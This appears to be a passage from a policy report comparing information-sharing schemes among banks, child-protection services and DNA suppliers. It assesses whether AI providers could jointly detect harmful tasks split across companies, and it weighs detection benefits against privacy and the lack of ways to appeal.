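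COSMIC covers only the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, 2026). A bank can share information about a customer only when the customer's unusual activity crosses a set threshold (WongPartnership, *Consultation Paper on the FI-FI Information Sharing Platform for AML/CFT*). The narrow scope and the threshold keep most customers' information off the platform. A bank may use the information it receives only against financial crime.

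In COSMIC's first year, the banks filed 461 additional reports of suspicious activity, involving 1.6 billion Singapore dollars, and closed 1,152 suspicious accounts. They also began to monitor more closely another 91 customers whose behaviour did not yet justify a report. These figures come from the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The sharing also exposed two suspicious networks, according to *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026).

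That is a good result for six banks, and the average report involved about 3.5 million Singapore dollars, so they do not seem to have used the platform for trivial cases. But a closed account does not prove a crime, and FATF's figures do not separate the launderers from the businesses that merely looked odd.

MAS plans to add more banks and more kinds of crime within two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS wants to balance this against the risk of undue *de-risking*, or dropping customers to avoid trouble. It has also said it will eventually make some sharing compulsory. Even a larger exchange would not track money abroad, and the lawyer Adam Maniam pointed out in Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that laundering often crosses borders.

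### Dutch banks that pooled everyone's payments

Both of those systems depend on one bank becoming suspicious first. Five Dutch banks tried to remove that dependence. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020, according to *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024), an account by a TMNL staff member.

Suppose a building firm pays €50,000 to a consultancy that uses a second bank. The consultancy pays a cleaning company that uses a third bank, and the cleaning company pays the building firm. Each bank sees its customer pay one business and receive money from another, which is normal. Somebody who could see all three payments would notice that the money had gone in a circle, which is a common way to disguise where it came from.

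The banks sent encrypted transaction data to TMNL, which combined it and looked for such patterns. TMNL sent each alert only to the banks involved, and the banks did not share information with each other (Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020)). Each bank then investigated on its own and decided whether to report the customer. According to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, the banks did not plan to tell TMNL what they found, in order to comply with privacy rules and avoid tipping off suspects. This would have made it hard for TMNL to learn which alerts were mistakes.

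TMNL's main purpose was to find suspicious activity that no bank could find alone. The design makes sense, but its benefit is unknown because neither TMNL nor the banks appear to have published how many alerts depended on the pooled data, or how many of those alerts exposed a crime.

The legal objections were more definite. In 2022 the Dutch data-protection authority warned that a bill to permit joint monitoring would open the door to mass surveillance by banks. The European Union then agreed a new money-laundering regulation that allows joint investigations only under strict conditions. TMNL lacked a legal basis for its existing method, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. The banks looked into continuing with less data (The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR*). In July 2024 they decided to wind down TMNL's operations and explore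 a model that would comply with the new law (O'Donoghue 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

To find split tasks before any of them became suspicious, AI companies would have to pool data much as TMNL did, and they would probably have a weaker case for doing so. TMNL handled payments, which banks already had a legal duty to monitor, whereas AI companies would be pooling information about what people had asked.

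### Customers whom banks suspect by mistake

Many of the warning signs that banks share have ordinary explanations. The Treasury's examples include a large transfer to a newly added payee and logins from distant places. Someone buying a used car on holiday could produce both.

The most critical official evidence comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (March 2026), which found that the checks had serious consequences for citizens, while their benefits were unknown. The ministers responsible and the central bank, which supervises the banks, do not evaluate the results. Nobody knows how many of the banks' reports concern money laundering. The quality of the reports varies from bank to bank, and neither the central bank nor the agency that receives them checks it. The audit covers the whole Dutch system, not TMNL alone, but pooling more data would not have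 fixed any of these problems.

Shared warnings can make a mistake much worse for the customer. In Britain, banks and other companies record suspected fraudsters in a database run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation. A record can last six years, and bank after bank may refuse to open an account for the person named in it. People can complain to the company that made the record, then to Cifas or the financial ombudsman, who has ordered companies to remove records that lacked enough evidence. This appeal process is workable, but someone who has lost a bank account may have to manage without one during it.

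Singapore's system is harder to challenge. One commentator in the Singapore Law Watch article advised against telling customers that they are on COSMIC's watchlist, because criminals could then hide evidence. As a partial safeguard, a bank should not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, according to The Edge Singapore. But a customer who does not know about a false warning cannot correct it. American banks are also not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicion report.

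### Child protection and the Lantern programme

Lantern lets technology and payment companies warn each other about child sexual abuse on their services. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023. It operates without a special statute. Members sign a legal agreement with each other and may share only what the law and their own privacy policies permit. Before uploading a signal, they must have evidence that somebody broke a company's rules against child abuse, and staff must review that evidence.

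By the end of 2025 Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Members shared 983,602 signals during the year. Of these, 574,702 were web addresses, 369,230 were hashes of files, and 32,729 were keywords or prompts for AI image generators and similar tools. Only 6,941 signals, or 0.7 per cent, contained information about an account, so almost all of them concerned material rather than people.

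Members reported that the signals helped them act against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025, not counting any that the original company had already dealt with. The figure was 102,082 in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, so it fell by more than two-thirds even though the number of companies contributing signals rose from eight to fifteen. The Tech Coalition says that reporting is voluntary and that yearly changes partly reflect how companies count. But it also acknowledges that members are sharing less information about accounts and that some signals arrive after the recipient has already found the problem, so a growing count of signals is poor evidence that an exchange is becoming more useful.

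Individual cases are more persuasive. In one, Meta was helping with a police investigation into abuse material and shared what it had found. Block, a payments company, then identified 18 Cash App accounts it linked to suspected sales or purchases of such material, closed them and reported them to the authorities. The payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's information, because a transfer between two adults usually looks the same whatever it is for.

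This is the best example from the three fields of one company's warning helping another recognise activity that had looked harmless. It worked because Meta had proof of a crime and Block could search for payments connected to it. When somebody splits an AI task across several companies, each may see only harmless-looking requests, with no company having proof of harm to share with the others.

Before the launch, the Tech Coalition hired the consultancy BSR to assess the risks to human rights. BSR warned that companies might close accounts because of unsubstantiated signals. A signal loses some of its context each time it passes from one company to another, so the recipient may not realise how weak the evidence was. If several companies act on the same mistake, the user may lose access to many services at once. BSR added that legal pressure could lead companies to act automatically on every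 signal.

Lantern's rules respond to most of these concerns. A company that receives a signal must investigate its own service and may act only if it finds a violation there. Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. According to BSR, members may not accept signals directly from governments and must disclose within 14 days any official attempt to access the database. When the suspected abuser is a child, companies take extra care and the Tech Coalition helps them limit who receives the signal.

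It is hard to judge how well the safeguards work. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a removed signal, so the total combines mistakes with signals that had expired. Appeals go to the company that closed the account, and there seems to be no joint process for someone banned by several companies. The Tech Coalition could make the safeguards easier to judge by publishing how many appeals succeeded after a ban based on a shared signal.

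### Why confirmed abuse is easier to share

An image of child abuse is illegal regardless of where it appears or what the person who posted it intended. A company that finds one can send its hash to thirty others, and each can search for the same file without knowing anything about the first user. Any company that finds a match can check the file for itself.

Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, is less clear-cut, since an early message may be only a question about school. Members of Lantern shared 2,375 signals about grooming in 2025, and 2,283 of them contained account information, because there is often no forbidden file to look for. But a company can usually read the whole conversation, and may know that one person is an adult pretending to be fourteen, so its reviewers can reach a conclusion before they warn anyone else.

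Lantern's main safeguard fails when a harmful task is split across AI providers. Suppose provider A notices that a user has asked about two parts of a dangerous project and warns provider B, where the same person has asked about a third. Provider B investigates and finds one ordinary chemistry question that breaks none of its rules, so under a rule like Lantern's it would have to leave the account alone. If B banned the user anyway, it would be relying on A's suspicion, which is the mistake BSR warned about. The companies could avoid both outcomes only by letting someone examine both sets of requests together, which would bring back the privacy problems that ended TMNL's work.

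### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a supplier as text and receive the molecule by post. Responsible suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But a customer could divide an order among several suppliers, as a user could split a task among AI providers, and screening each order separately may not reveal what the customer is trying to make. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists split orders among the hardest problems for regulators.

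No American law makes every supplier screen its orders, but the Biden and Trump administrations have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that do. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the same group, reports that experts estimate about 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened, and that nobody formally checks how well the other suppliers screen theirs. Under voluntary British guidance from October 2024, suppliers should check both orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a new Biotech Act.

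The most relevant proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, in the United States. Suppliers would have to verify customers' identity and legitimacy and screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences. They would also have to send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared mechanism, which would look for orders divided among suppliers. Commerce or an independent organisation would run the mechanism, and the information would have to be in a form that protected customers' privacy.

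Inspectors would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. To reduce the burden on honest customers, the bill would let suppliers offer universities a faster review and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. California is considering a similar law, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for one national standard because buyers could easily avoid rules that vary by state.

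Dangerous DNA orders split across companies are much easier to find through a shared search than harmful tasks split across AI providers. Once experts have listed a dangerous sequence, they know exactly what the whole looks like, and a piece of it can resemble that sequence much more closely than anything else. A question about laboratory equipment could be part of many different projects, nearly all of them legitimate.

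The list also allows companies to share less, because orders with no apparent connection to a listed sequence need not enter the mechanism. Most researchers' work would therefore stay with their own supplier. But a list is less useful against new designs, so the bill would also fund research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. That is still easier than predicting what somebody intends to do with the answer to an ordinary question.

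Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better gene synthesis screening, but there are no results from shared screening yet. Screening at this one checkpoint also cannot catch dangerous projects that need no synthetic DNA.

### Four conditions for useful sharing

Experience in these three fields suggests that sharing works best when companies agree on what to look for, know who their customers are, are legally allowed to warn each other, and give wrongly suspected people a way to object. None of the fields fully meets all four conditions.

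| Condition | Banking | Child protection | DNA orders | Split AI tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Crimes are defined, but payments are ambiguous | Very clear for known images, less so for early grooming | Clear for listed sequences, less so for new designs | Only for combinations that experts have already described |
| Reliable identity | Good, except for front companies and borrowed accounts | Often weak, so companies compare several details | Uneven now; the US bill would require checks | Weak for most accounts |
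| Legal cover | Statutes in the US and Singapore; too little for TMNL | Contracts and existing law | Pending in the US bill | Partial, and better for hacking than for biology |
| Appeal | Often weak, because customers may not know of a warning | Each company handles its own | None for customers in the US bill | No known joint process |

Some AI requests could meet most of these conditions, especially applications for vetted access, which providers could check against each other's refusals. Forging documents is a specific wrong, the applicant has given a name, and the application form can ask for permission to consult other providers. The provider can also tell the applicant about the refusal and let them respond, so someone who made an honest mistake with their documents could correct it before other companies turned them away.

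The next best case for sharing signals is a user whom one provider has caught seeking plainly forbidden help. The provider's own staff can review the evidence, much as a Lantern member does before it uploads a signal. The user's identity is less certain, because they can open an account elsewhere with different details. American companies could probably share a hashed email address under existing law, but they would need to add a way to appeal. The same applies to large distillation campaigns, where appeals matter even more because the accused may be a competitor.

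The 2015 Act may protect a warning about a planned cyberattack, but perhaps not a warning based on a few ordinary programming questions. Other providers would also struggle to confirm a suspicion based on such questions.

Harmless requests from an unverified user don't meet the first two conditions, which are also the hardest to meet. Congress could write a safe harbour for AI companies as it did for banks, and the companies could set up an appeals panel within months. Neither step would help a provider work out which of its millions of ordinary questions belong together, or who asked the rest of them. Expert checklists could define a few of the most dangerous projects, and identity checks could cover the accounts that use the most capable biology models. Within those limits, a small exchange modelled on COSMIC might work if companies could share information about a user only after that user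 crossed set thresholds. It would miss people who stayed below the threshold at every company, as COSMIC presumably does.
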